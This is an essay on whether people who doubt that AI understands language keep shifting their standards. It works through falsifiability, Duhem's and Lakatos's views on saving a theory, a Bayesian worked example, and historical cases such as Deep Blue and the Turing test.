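# Moving goalposts and falsifiability in the claim that AI does not really understand

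## The dispute and the distinctions it turns on

Many people accept that artificial intelligence (AI) systems can write essays, translate and pass examinations, but deny that the systems understand any of it. This view, understanding-based skepticism, is sometimes only a claim that something is missing. Often skeptics also infer that systems without understanding will break on unfamiliar problems, or will stop improving before they reach human ability. Critics object that skeptics redefine "real understanding" each time a machine passes a test for it, so that no result could count against them. Skeptics answer that the old tests were poor measures of understanding.

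One example is an argument between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Marcus had collected questions that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, got wrong. By Alexander's account, Marcus considered GPT-2 a fair test of whether a system can learn to use language correctly just from a great deal of text, and took its failure as proof that something more was necessary. In his 2022 post *My Bet*, Alexander put the same questions, word for word, to an advanced version of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, including a numerical reasoning question about trophies on a table. OpenAI might have coached the new model on Marcus's published examples, so Alexander also tried a similar question of his own for each one, and found no sign of coaching. He took the results as evidence that making models larger fixes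 such errors.

In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, a post aimed mainly at Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, Marcus wrote "My goalposts haven't shifted". He still wanted a system that knows what it is talking about, and he said GPT still did not know.

Alexander and Marcus could both be right. Marcus wanted more than answers to a list of questions, so a newer model can answer the old ones without being what he wanted. Whether he changed his standard depends on what the questions were for. They may have been samples from whole classes of problem (physical reasoning, social reasoning, keeping track of objects and people) that he expected to stay hard. In that case, new failures of the same kind support him, and a model that stopped failing across the class would count against him. If understanding was supposed to consist of answering those particular questions, he lost the argument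 when GPT-3 answered them.

The charge of moving the goalposts is also made against many people other than Marcus. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, by Deni Ellis Béchard (November 2025), starts from a friend's remark that most people in 1995 would have called the intelligence of today's systems humanlike. Béchard also reports the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's view that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever machines meet the old definition, and dismiss the newly matched skill as mechanical, to keep humanity distinct. The remark about 1995 is a weaker argument than it looks, because people who had never probed such a system for its failures might have been impressed too easily.

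A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, *LLMs have made no progress on any of these problems*, makes the skeptic's reply by arguing that researchers can properly use test results to measure performance, but not to place systems on a line that leads to general intelligence. The commenter applies this to most such tests and compares them with IQ tests, so the objection does not depend on AI having just passed a particular test. The same reasoning may also weaken skeptics' evidence, because if a good score is weak evidence that a system has an ability, a bad score may be weak evidence that it lacks it. In that case, GPT-2's mistakes proved less than Marcus thought.

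### Models, benchmarks and claims that can fail

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, Harvard computer scientist Stratos Idreos explains that the weights start out random. Engineers pass data through the network and adjust the weights when the result is wrong, until the outputs settle on the right answers. Networks trained on text usually learn by predicting missing words. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun* (2022), LeCun gives the example of a sentence in which a cat is chasing a blank in the kitchen. The network scores every word in its vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities, with "mouse" presumably near the top. GPT models predict what comes next, and produce an answer by doing this repeatedly.

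That procedure is defined without reference to kitchens or mice as such, which is a large part of why some people doubt that the resulting network understands anything. Others don't share the doubt because the procedure does not specify what a network must contain to predict well.

Developers now seldom run a model on its own. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, use the term harness for the code around a model that builds its prompts, calls outside tools, tracks the state of the task and loops until the work is finished. When a model passes a test inside a harness, the model and harness have passed it together. This does not necessarily refute a skeptic who predicted that the model alone would fail, but it probably refutes one who predicted that "AI" would fail.

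A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems with one another and over time.

The philosopher Karl Popper made falsifiability famous as the mark of a scientific statement. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. Nobody has to carry out the test soon, and the claim may well be true. "No language model will answer Marcus's question about the trophies" is falsifiable, but "Language models do not understand numbers" becomes falsifiable only when its author adds what a system without that understanding cannot do. An unfalsifiable statement is not necessarily false or empty, since definitions are unfalsifiable too and nobody can do without them, but taken alone it gives no reason to expect one result over another.

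### What a system is, and what it will fail to do

The sentence about numbers, as it stands, is a constitutive claim, meaning one about what a system is or lacks, whatever it can do. Cheryl Chen, a philosopher at Harvard, makes such a claim in the Harvard Gazette. She holds that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not. Someone who says "It's raining", for example, knows about weather and has felt rain on their skin. No number of good answers about rain would refute her claim, because it is not about the answers ChatGPT gives.

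The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* takes the position about as far as it can go. The essay builds on Ada Lovelace's nineteenth-century remark that a computing machine "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". The essayist expects computers to keep performing feats that look like thought, but credits those feats to human progress and denies that the machines think. Nobody writes the weights of a trained network by hand, so it is unclear whether "know how to order" describes what its makers do. This objection is to the essay's reasoning, and another passed test would not strengthen it.

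A predictive claim, by contrast, is a claim that a system will fail at stated tasks because it lacks understanding. Some people hold one kind of view without the other. Asked on the podcast about people who call prediction "just statistics" and not intelligence, LeCun replied that such discussions are "kind of pointless" and that intelligence may well be statistics of a particular kind. A few minutes later he said that the most intelligent systems had less common sense than a house cat, and that self-driving cars had not mastered driving after millions of hours of simulated practice, while teenagers need about 20 hours. These claims, made in 2022, are about performance and can be checked. Idreos, on the other hand, allows that models may lack understanding but doesn't infer a limit on what they can do. He foresees specialized models that find cures for rare diseases even if they don't know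 what disease is.

The two kinds of claim are easy to confuse. Suppose a skeptic starts from Chen's condition and argues that a language model has never been rained on, so it does not understand "it is raining", so it will give bad advice about when to carry an umbrella. The last step is a prediction, and it follows only with an auxiliary assumption, a further premise that connects the theory to a result. Here the assumption is that only those who have stood in the rain can give good advice about it. If the model's advice turns out to be excellent, the assumption is false, but Chen's condition is unaffected. A critic who concludes that the model understands rain is mistaken, because the condition concerned experience. A skeptic who replies that the model still doesn't understand, and predicts the next failure on that basis, makes a worse mistake, because the assumption linking lack of understanding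 to failure has just turned out to be false.

Understanding also needs to be distinguished from capability, intelligence and consciousness. Capability is what a system can do on stated tasks under stated conditions, including the harness, and whether it amounts to understanding is part of the dispute. In *The AI effect today*, Krašovec (2025) adopts a working definition of intelligence as the ability to make autonomous decisions that suit the environment one senses. A system might have that ability without grasping what its words mean. Consciousness is having experiences at all. A theory may or may not make it a condition of understanding, and Chen's example of rain on the skin hints that it could be one. Some philosophers locate understanding in what a system can do, and others in how it does it. The best-known argument against the first view is John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment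 about a man who handles Chinese symbols by rule without knowing Chinese.

The separation also matters outside philosophy. Scientific American reports that under the agreement Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, an expert panel must verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached artificial general intelligence. OpenAI's charter defines this as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition concerns only capability, so a panelist who doubts that AI understands anything could still vote yes.

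### Tests that define and tests that indicate

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. This can be treated as a defining test, meaning that passing it is what thinking or understanding consists in, so a pass settles the question. It can also be treated as an indicator test, which supplies evidence but can mislead.

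Turing's own words do not quite present his test as either a definition of thinking or evidence of it. *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that he thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion. He instead made a prediction about usage, that within about fifty years people would speak of computers as thinking without any qualms. The essay adds that ordinary people credit one another with thought because of a human appearance and coherent replies, and that Turing accepted this everyday criterion, which brings the test close to a definition. A reader who found the criterion superficial would treat the test as evidence at most. Because Turing left so much open in 1950, people can disagree in good faith about what passing was supposed to show.

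An experiment by Keyon Vafa, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, and his colleagues shows the problem with mistaking an indicator for a definition. They trained a model on street directions in Manhattan, and it gave accurate routes between pairs of points 99 percent of the time. The team then tried to reconstruct the map implied by the model's outputs. The result had invented roads, leaps across Central Park and diagonal streets through the right-angled grid. Vafa says the model has one map when it turns right and a completely different one when it turns left.

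Someone who thinks that knowing Manhattan consists in giving correct directions has to conclude that the model knew Manhattan, and will see the map as a second demand that the researchers added after the model had met the first. But Vafa's stated criterion is a stable model of the world that lets a system generalize to unfamiliar conditions. Accurate routes were a sign of such a model and the map was a closer look at it, so the evidence improved without the criterion changing. The finding concerns one model and one city, and it does not show that general-purpose chat systems are incoherent in the same way. Vafa grants that large language models sometimes do well on questions they have presumably never seen, such as the right order for balancing a marble on a beach ball on a stove pot on grass.

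Critics who accuse skeptics of moving the goalposts have the opposite confusion in mind. A skeptic presents a test as decisive, a machine passes, and the skeptic explains that the test was only ever an indicator. Psychologists have long dealt with the underlying problem. *What is Intelligence?*, a University of Salzburg lecture, explains that nobody can measure a construct such as intelligence, only an operational definition of it, which is never the construct itself. On that view every test of understanding is an indicator, and a skeptic who says so before the result has a sound general reason for not conceding after one pass. That skeptic should still say which indicators, or how many, would change their mind, because otherwise anyone could use "no test is decisive" to defend any view forever.

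### The AI effect

The suspicion that people discount whatever machines can do, a tendency called the AI effect, is about as old as the field's first successes. The historian Pamela McCorduck gave the classic description in *Machines Who Think* (1979). She wrote that every time somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers or solve simple informal problems, a chorus of critics replied "but that's not thinking".

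Hofstadter attributed the best-known wording, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", to the computer scientist Larry Tesler in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Tesler disowned that wording, writing in his *CV* that he had actually said, around 1970, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He explains that he was mocking people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who must therefore find another name for anything a machine or an animal can do.

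Tesler's date is based on his own recollection. Garson O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, a note that accompanies his research for the website Quote Investigator, lists the printed versions by date. The earliest is from 1971, when the British AI researcher Donald Michie credited Bertram Raphael with suggesting that AI is a collective name for problems that people do not yet know how to solve properly by computer. Rapaport's *Some Definitions of "Artificial Intelligence"* locates the remark on page 101 of a volume edited by Findler and Meltzer. Anonymous variants multiplied in the 1980s, among them "If it works, it isn't AI". Three well-known books credit a version to John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, but all three rely on a single 2012 article, and the earliest attribution O'Toole found is from October 2011, after McCarthy's death.

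Raphael's version is hardly an accusation. It describes how finished work moves out of a research field, as when symbolic mathematics, once a goal of AI, became part of the study of algorithms. Reclassifying a program in this way does not mean denying that it understands something. Tesler and McCorduck, however, accuse people of a bad habit of judgement, and theirs is the version relevant to skepticism about whether AI understands.

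Krašovec, a philosopher at the University of Ljubljana, makes the accusation most forcefully. He argues that denials of machine intelligence always come after a machine succeeds at a task, and that nobody says beforehand that the task needs no genuine intelligence. He thinks people expect an intelligent machine to be self-aware because they experience their own intelligence as self-awareness. The machine plainly is not self-aware, so they resolve the conflict by denying that it is intelligent. He also thinks this habit was relatively rare when machines were weak. Users then tended to make the opposite error of reading feelings and awareness into simple software, which is called the ELIZA effect after a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist.

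This is a plausible account of why someone might discount a machine's success, but it does not show that any particular discount is wrong. McCorduck's sentence is also weak support for the word "always", since it is one historian's impression and not a count of what critics said before and after. She describes critics already dismissing checkers programs, which fits badly with the idea that such denials were rare in the early decades.

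In a later version, people change their minds because they have found out how the thing is done, not because a machine has done it, as Tesler's scoffers do. In 2002 *Wired* quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks as saying that once people figure out a piece of intelligence, it stops seeming magical and they call it just a computation. O'Toole's list has a forerunner from 1982, "If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI". The notebook entry *Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar point about route planning, which every phone now does and nobody regards as the work of a mind. It leaves open whether "intelligence" is so ill-defined that people remove from it whatever they come to understand. Finding out how a machine does something can be a real reason to revise an opinion of what the task required, but its success alone cannot.

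## What counts as moving the goalposts

To accuse a skeptic of moving the goalposts is to say that they changed their standard because a machine had met it. Skeptics also change their standards for good reasons, so the accusation needs a definition under which some skeptics would turn out to be innocent. A critic who makes it should have to show four things:

1. One person, or one research programme, stated a criterion for understanding.
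2. A machine met that criterion.
3. The same person or programme then replaced it.
4. They had no reason for the change apart from the machine's success.

### Hard cases for each condition

Most published accusations of moving the goalposts do not say who set the original criterion. Chopra (2014), in *Artificial Intelligence and Real Understanding*, describes the quarrel as a loop. Critics point to something no machine can do, enthusiasts announce that a machine has done it, critics reply that it was never so hard, enthusiasts complain about the goalposts, and critics find something else. Scientific American similarly describes chess as mattering less to discussions of intelligence after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and says that "we" raise the bar. An opinion piece in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore also warns that "we" may go on redefining intelligence to keep machines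 out. None of these accounts names anyone who said that chess would settle the matter and took it back after 1997.

Skeptics can appear to move the goalposts even if none of them changes their criterion. Suppose ten skeptics each hold a different fixed criterion for understanding, ranging from easy to hard. Each time a machine meets the easiest remaining criterion, the skeptic who held it concedes and leaves the argument. Those still arguing hold harder criteria, so an observer who treats the skeptics as a single person will see the standard rise over time.

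A critic can reasonably treat some groups as one speaker, such as a laboratory or a set of co-authors who publish under a shared definition. For a looser crowd, the critic has to find the people who staked their view on a test and see what they said after AI passed it. If they conceded, nobody moved the goalposts. If they stayed skeptics on new grounds, the critic can at least direct the charge at specific people.

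It can also be hard to tell whether a machine has met a criterion, even when a named person has put it in print. Chopra's post quotes Gary Marcus, who offered the ability to "read a newspaper as well as a human can" as a proper ambition for AI. Chatbots now summarize newspaper articles and answer questions about them, but the phrase doesn't specify which human, how many mistakes are allowed, or whether the reader should notice that today's story contradicts yesterday's. Two honest people could read the same transcript and disagree about whether the machine had met the criterion.

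Alan Turing made a more exact forecast, that machines would play his imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates the question of whether a machine has done this from the question of what it would show about thought. A skeptic who never accepted that it would show anything can concede that a machine has succeeded and still deny that it thinks. Hauser (2001), in *Look Who's Moving the Goal Posts Now*, held that the forecast about the game had failed abjectly but that Turing's other forecast, about how people would come to talk of machines, had come true. A critic writing then could have declared the skeptics refuted or not, depending on which forecast the critic chose.

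Replacement is obvious when a skeptic drops one test and names another, but much less obvious when the words stay the same. Someone might say "machines cannot reason" in 2015, meaning that they cannot solve unfamiliar logic puzzles, and say it again ten years later, meaning that they do not solve them as people do. In the chapter *Falsifiability* of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Karl Popper allows scientists to change a definition if the change is useful, but requires them to examine the altered theory afresh, as if it were new, and forbids "surreptitious alterations of usage". Under that rule, the person who kept the sentence and changed its meaning has replaced the criterion. This is worse than replacing it openly, because nobody knows that there is a new claim to examine. Changing the test while keeping the definition, as the makers of the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks say they do,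 is a different matter.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is the hardest case for the last condition, because he admits to the other three. In *Thoughts on AI Progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) writes that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. He had thought general understanding, few-shot learning (picking up a task from a handful of examples) and reasoning were sufficient for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and he says developers keep solving them. He now thinks AGI takes more, and he defends the shift openly.

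His reason is AI companies' revenue. He defines AGI as a system that can completely automate about 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs. Firms would pay trillions of dollars a year for that, he argues, and they pay AI companies nothing close to it. This reason doesn't depend on the models' success on tests, so his change of mind is not a goalpost move. He also kept the 95 percent target and revised his view of which abilities would be enough to reach it. Nor does he base his skepticism on a lack of understanding, since he counts general understanding among the solved problems.

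That defence assumes that firms would quickly adopt a sufficiently capable machine. Many people explain the modest sales by the time businesses take to adopt any new technology. Patel calls this explanation "cope", and replies that skilled immigrants fit into the economy at once and that a machine with their abilities would too. If firms would adopt such a machine more slowly than he thinks, low sales are weak evidence about what the models can do.

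### Why no test refutes a theory alone

Patel's problem with his premise is very general. The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that physicists never test a hypothesis by itself. To get a prediction, they must add assumptions about their instruments, the surroundings and much else. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains, a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, and the physicist still has to decide which to give up.

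Duhem's example was the speed of light in water. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied that it travels slower. Léon Foucault found by experiment that it travels slower. Duhem denied that this refuted the idea that light consists of particles, because physicists could have built a different system of optics on that idea if they had wanted to.

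Duhem did not think every such adjustment was reasonable. In *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, Gillies (1995) recounts what Duhem said about Jean-Baptiste Biot, who defended the particle theory for years by adjusting one assumption after another and gave it up after Foucault's result. Biot could have kept the theory without contradicting himself, but Duhem thought that resisting any longer would have shown a lack of "good sense". The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point from physics to all beliefs. Someone sufficiently attached to the belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street could keep it whatever they saw there, if necessary by deciding that they were hallucinating. Gillies thinks that even Duhem's narrower thesis has exceptions. For example, Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus would be false if astronomers found enough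 positions of one planet that did not fit any such ellipse.

In the dispute over AI, the auxiliary assumption may be "nothing can pass this examination without understanding". If the system passes, either that assumption or the claim that the system does not understand is false, and a skeptic can logically give up the assumption. Enthusiasts similarly protect their claim when a model fails and they blame the wording of the question or the harness. A narrow prediction such as "no language model will answer the question about the trophies" is more like Kepler's law, since one clear success would refute it.

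Duhem's "good sense" is little help in deciding when an attempt to rescue a theory has gone too far. Duhem himself rejected Einstein's theory of relativity. Popper and the philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to find a firmer standard.

### Rescues that add content and rescues that do not

Popper accepted that a determined person can save any theory, and he listed four ways to do it: adding an ad hoc hypothesis, changing a definition, doubting the experimenter, and doubting the theorist's competence. Skeptics about AI use versions of most of these when they say that the model must have seen the questions, that answering them is not real reasoning, or that the company marked its own work. Popper allowed a new auxiliary assumption if it made the theory more severely testable. He objected to George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz's proposal that moving bodies contract, which they made after Albert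 Michelson and Edward Morley had failed to detect the ether, the medium that light was supposed to travel through. He thought the proposal had no testable consequences and served only to restore agreement with the experiment.

The claim that a model had already seen the questions easily passes Popper's rule, because it implies that the model will do worse on newly written ones. Alexander's fresh questions for GPT-3 tested this claim, and the results went against it. A skeptic who says instead that the model only imitates reasoning, but cannot name anything that imitation would get wrong, has added nothing to test.

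Lakatos was more lenient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he judged research programmes, each a series of theories that share a "hard core" of central claims. Scientists may alter the "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions around the core to save it. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts something that neither its predecessor nor its rivals predicted, and if some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if the new versions predict nothing new, or if their novel predictions keep failing. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos describes the requirement for progress as "corroborated excess empirical content".

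The discovery of Neptune is the standard example of a good rescue of a theory. In the 1840s Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, and in 1846 observers found it less than one degree (52 arcminutes) from the predicted place. Le Verrier then tried the same thing with Mercury, whose orbit was turning about 41 arcseconds per century faster than predicted. He proposed a planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit. No such planet exists, and the anomaly remained unexplained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity in 1915. According to *How to Never Be Wrong* (Gershman, 2018), Le Verrier died convinced that Vulcan existed.

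Vulcan was still a respectable proposal because astronomers could look for it. Neither Popper nor Lakatos claimed that a legitimate rescue of a theory must be correct. A skeptic can therefore have a good, checkable reason for dropping a test that AI has passed and still be wrong about whether AI understands.

The usual example of a bad rescue is the epicycle, a small circle on which a planet rides while the circle's centre moves around the earth. *Summits and Goalposts*, a Substack essay by gus1365199 that applies Lakatos to AI, repeats the familiar story that Ptolemaic astronomers kept adding epicycles to save the earth-centred model. Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, calls that story a "latter-day myth". He recomputed the main planetary tables of the thirteenth century and found that they used plain Ptolemaic theory, with a single epicycle for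 each outer planet. The daily positions he generated from them for three centuries agreed closely with the leading almanac of around 1500. By his count, Copernicus needed 18 circles for the motions in longitude and Ptolemy needed 15.

Astronomers did not really pile up epicycles, though the story is a useful picture of a degenerating programme. Lakatos's own example was Marxism, which he accused of explaining away each failed prediction. The epicycle story is also a warning to critics of AI skepticism. For generations, writers described Ptolemaic astronomers as endlessly patching their theory, and the description survived because few of those writers had checked the astronomical tables.

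The hard core of understanding-based skepticism is the claim that current systems do not understand, and the belt is a list of tasks that supposedly cannot be done without understanding. If skeptics respond to each success by crossing the task off the list, their programme is degenerating. To be progressive, they have to predict errors that a system without understanding will make and that their opponents do not expect. "The next model will still make silly mistakes" does not qualify, since nearly every enthusiast would agree. Vafa's team found an incoherent map behind a model's accurate Manhattan directions, and a result like that would have supported a skeptic who had predicted it. Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating programme, though, and he insisted that such programmes sometimes recover. On his account, a critic can fairly say that the skeptics' programme is degenerating,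 but not that this shows it to be false.

### A worked example with probabilities

Lakatos's standard applies to a series of theories over years. To decide what to believe right after a machine passes a test, one can use Bayes' rule, which gives the right change in a probability given new evidence. Dorling (1982) argued in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* that the rule also limits how people may divide the blame when evidence bears on several hypotheses at once.

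Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 0.1 probability that a certain system understands. She also thinks a system with understanding would pass a given test with probability 0.9, and one without it with probability 0.05. The system passes. The prior probability that it would both understand and pass was 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the prior probability that it would pass without understanding was 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. Her new probability that it understands is therefore 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or about 0.67. She now thinks understanding is more likely than not, because a pass was 18 times as probable with understanding as without it, a figure called the likelihood ratio.

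She does not like this, and decides that the test was easier to pass than she had thought. She raises the probability of passing without understanding from 0.05 to 0.6. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.5, and her probability for understanding after the pass is now 0.09 / 0.63, or 0.14.

The revision also makes a failure weaker evidence. A failure would have lowered her probability from 0.1 to 0.012 on the old figures, but would lower it only to 0.027 on the new ones.

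| Chance of passing without understanding | Probability of understanding after a pass | Probability of understanding after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.012 |
| 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.027 |

If earlier models failed this test and she cited the failures as strong evidence, she now has to treat them as weaker evidence. A skeptic who uses 0.05 for last year's failures and 0.6 for this year's pass is applying inconsistent standards. Checking whether the skeptic has also given the old failures less weight is perhaps the most practical way to test the charge of moving the goalposts, because it doesn't require guessing at motives.

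The best evidence for changing the figure from 0.05 to 0.6 comes from systems that everybody agrees do not understand, because the figure describes systems without understanding. If a short program that counts keywords passes the test, 0.05 was wrong, whether or not the large model understands. It would also be wrong if researchers found the answers in the training data. Rowbottom (2010), in *Corroboration and Auxiliary Hypotheses*, makes the general point that scientists can test auxiliary assumptions separately and accept or reject them on the results. Reasons of this kind would have been just as good if the machine had failed, so they are independent of its success.

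The argument "it passed, it obviously does not understand, so the test must be passable without understanding" is circular if she uses it to justify moving all the way to 0.6 for the chance that a system without understanding passes. But it is partly sound. Suppose she had not been certain of her original figure of 0.05, and had given a probability of 0.1 to the test being leaky, with a true figure of 0.6. The pass then raises her probability that the test is leaky from 0.1 to 0.34, and her probability for understanding rises too, to 0.49. The pass justifies some doubt about the test, but far less than she would need to keep her probability for understanding at 0.14.

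Her starting point matters a great deal. If she had begun with a probability of 0.01 for understanding and the same doubts about the test, then after the pass she would assign 0.08 to understanding and 0.53 to a leaky test. She would be right to think that the test was probably at fault. Gershman emphasizes that people who are much surer of a central belief than of the assumptions around it will rationally put most of the blame on the assumptions. What looks like stubbornness may therefore be ordinary inference. But even this skeptic has to become eight times as confident in understanding as she was, and one who reports no change has made a mistake.

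Strevens (2001), in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, disputes this way of dividing blame. He argues that the standard Bayesian answer begs the question against people who think Duhem's problem has no solution, and he offers a different one. Also, nobody knows the right starting probabilities for machine understanding, so the calculation cannot settle whether a model understands. It can still show that someone's reactions to passed and failed tests are inconsistent.

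### Criteria that nobody had stated

Skeptics can also argue that they never moved the criterion because they had not yet been able to state it. People recognize friendship, understanding or wit without being able to define them. They propose a test that seems to capture one of these qualities, but when a machine passes, they see at once that the quality is missing. On this defence, the test was a bad description of a standard they held all along.

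*Summits and Goalposts* gives a good example from a graduate seminar on a book about friendship with chatbots. The author asked why, if people can have real friendships entirely through text, they could not have them with an AI. One student who had made such friends realized that those friendships had always included an unspoken assumption that they would meet if one of them travelled near the other. The student had never thought of this as part of friendship until there were potential friends who could not meet anyone.

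The obvious objection is that any skeptic could make this discovery after any defeat.

A skeptic can say "Now I see what I really meant" just as easily after a system wins at chess, passes an examination or takes over half the jobs in an office. Because this defence fits every outcome, we cannot tell from it whether a particular skeptic is using it honestly.

The student's criterion survives the objection because we can check it against how people felt before AI companions existed. People already had online friends, and we can ask whether they would have felt hurt if such a friend had come to town and not called. If so, they held the assumption before they had any motive to invent it. A newly discovered criterion for understanding should meet the same standard. It should fit the judgements people already made about one another, such as those about schoolchildren who recite without following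 or doctors who know the textbook but misread the patient. If most humans whom we credit with understanding would also fail it, the skeptic has probably invented it to exclude AI.

A skeptic who says that their last criterion failed to capture what they meant by understanding is also admitting that they are not very good at stating it, so their next criterion deserves less confidence. After three or four such admissions, an AI's failure on the latest test is poor evidence that it lacks understanding, because the skeptic's record suggests that this test is another bad description of it.

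Patel expects to be in this position himself. He predicts that by 2030 the AI companies will have made real progress on continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job, which he thinks is the main thing missing. He also predicts that they will earn hundreds of billions of dollars without having automated all knowledge work, and that he will then say AGI needs "X, Y, and Z" as well. Even if he has an honest reason for each revision, the series could be degenerating in Lakatos's sense if none of the added requirements led to any predictions. But his forecast can turn out to be wrong, because it includes a date and a rough revenue figure.

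## What was said before and after machines passed: chess, the Turing test and Winograd schemas

Patel's forecast runs until 2030, but machines have already passed several older tests. Some people wrote about those tests both before and after machines passed them. Their texts have dates, so a critic can check them against the four conditions for a goalpost move.

### Chess

Douglas Hofstadter's change of mind about chess is the best documented. Béchard cites him in Scientific American as a critic of people who keep redefining intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter listed ten questions about the future of AI and answered them with what he called speculations, personal opinions that might change as the field developed. One question was whether any chess program would ever be able to beat everyone. He answered that no program that only played chess would. The programs that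 could do it would be "programs of general intelligence" and as temperamental as people, and one might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

Hofstadter was predicting what the first unbeatable chess program would be like, not proposing chess as a test of thought. But his prediction implies a criterion, because if only a general intelligence can beat everyone at chess, a program that does so must be one. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who later helped design the Winograd schema test, recalled in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that the speculation had seemed far-fetched to him in 1979, though he allowed that this might be hindsight.

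In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won its first game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match 4–2 (Horgan, *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*). The Spokesman-Review quoted Hofstadter's reaction to that first game: "My God, I used to think chess required thought." He said he now realized that it did not. He added that Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, but that a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, much as people can fly without flapping their wings. IBM's team spent the next 15 months redesigning hardware, doubling the machine's calculating power and improving its chess. Deep Blue won a six-game rematch on 11 May 1997 (Hoekenga, 2007, *Mind over Machine*).

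Hofstadter gave up his criterion more than a year before a machine met it, but that isn't much of a defence by itself. After the first game anyone could see that a machine was going to meet it, and withdrawing a criterion just before that happens is hardly better than withdrawing it just after.

Hofstadter's reason is a better defence. Deep Blue did nothing but play chess at the highest level, and he had said that no such program would exist. Davis, writing between the two matches, pointed out that it knew nothing of strategies or forks, could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" and could only produce the next move. Hofstadter had to conclude either that such a machine had general intelligence or that top-level chess did not need it, and the first was plainly false. He could have learned what Deep Blue lacked by looking at how IBM had built it, even if it had lost every game.

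Davis called the speculation "thoroughly disproved by the event", but thought that the 1996 match proved Hofstadter right at a deeper level. Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, finding where the program was weak and exploiting it. Davis added that even if a later program overcame this strategy, the essential point would still hold, that a reasoner who can abstract is far more creative and adaptive than one who cannot. Nobody can accuse him of moving the goalposts in 1997, because he had already said that a defeat would not change his mind, but this also means that Kasparov's victory can't have been much evidence for his view.

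Other skeptics argued after the rematch that chess had never mattered. Selmer Bringsjord, who taught logic and AI at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, published "Chess Is Too Easy" in 1998. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, he held that computers might one day beat grandmasters routinely and still never equal their makers intellectually. Time's *How Hard Is Chess* compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator. People need their minds to do arithmetic, it argued, but they take a calculator as evidence that arithmetic can be done without a mind, not that the calculator has one.

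Critics usually mean these two reactions when they say the goalposts moved after Deep Blue. To support that charge, a critic would need an earlier text in which Bringsjord or the writer in Time said that chess would settle the question. The calculator argument has a different weakness, because a skeptic can use it to conclude that any task a machine learns needs no mind. The skeptic therefore needs a separate reason for thinking that the machine lacks one.

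Hofstadter remained far more interested in how people think than in what machines achieve. In James Somers's 2013 profile, excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he granted that Deep Blue played very good chess but asked "so what?", since its play revealed nothing about how Kasparov sees a chessboard. Another excerpt, in The Dish's *An Architect Of A.I* (2013), describes him drifting out of a field that aimed to make machines perform by any means available. A skeptic who always finds a new excuse would be expected to find one for large language models, but in 2023 Hofstadter publicly changed his mind about deep learning and talked about what terrified him in it.

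Hofstadter had at least implied a criterion, and Deep Blue met it in 1997. He had replaced it by then, but for a reason that did not depend on the machine's success. His case therefore fails the fourth condition, and he simply made a prediction that turned out wrong.

### The Turing test

Critics published objections to Turing's 1950 proposal long before any machine could pass. Gunderson argued in 1964 that the test might be too easy because human judges are fallible. The philosopher Ned Block objected in 1981 with an argument about a machine that merely looks up stored replies. French complained in 2000 that the test was too hard, since the machine must deceive while the person need only be honest. By 2009 a survey had counted more than 800 separate claims and counter-arguments in the debate.

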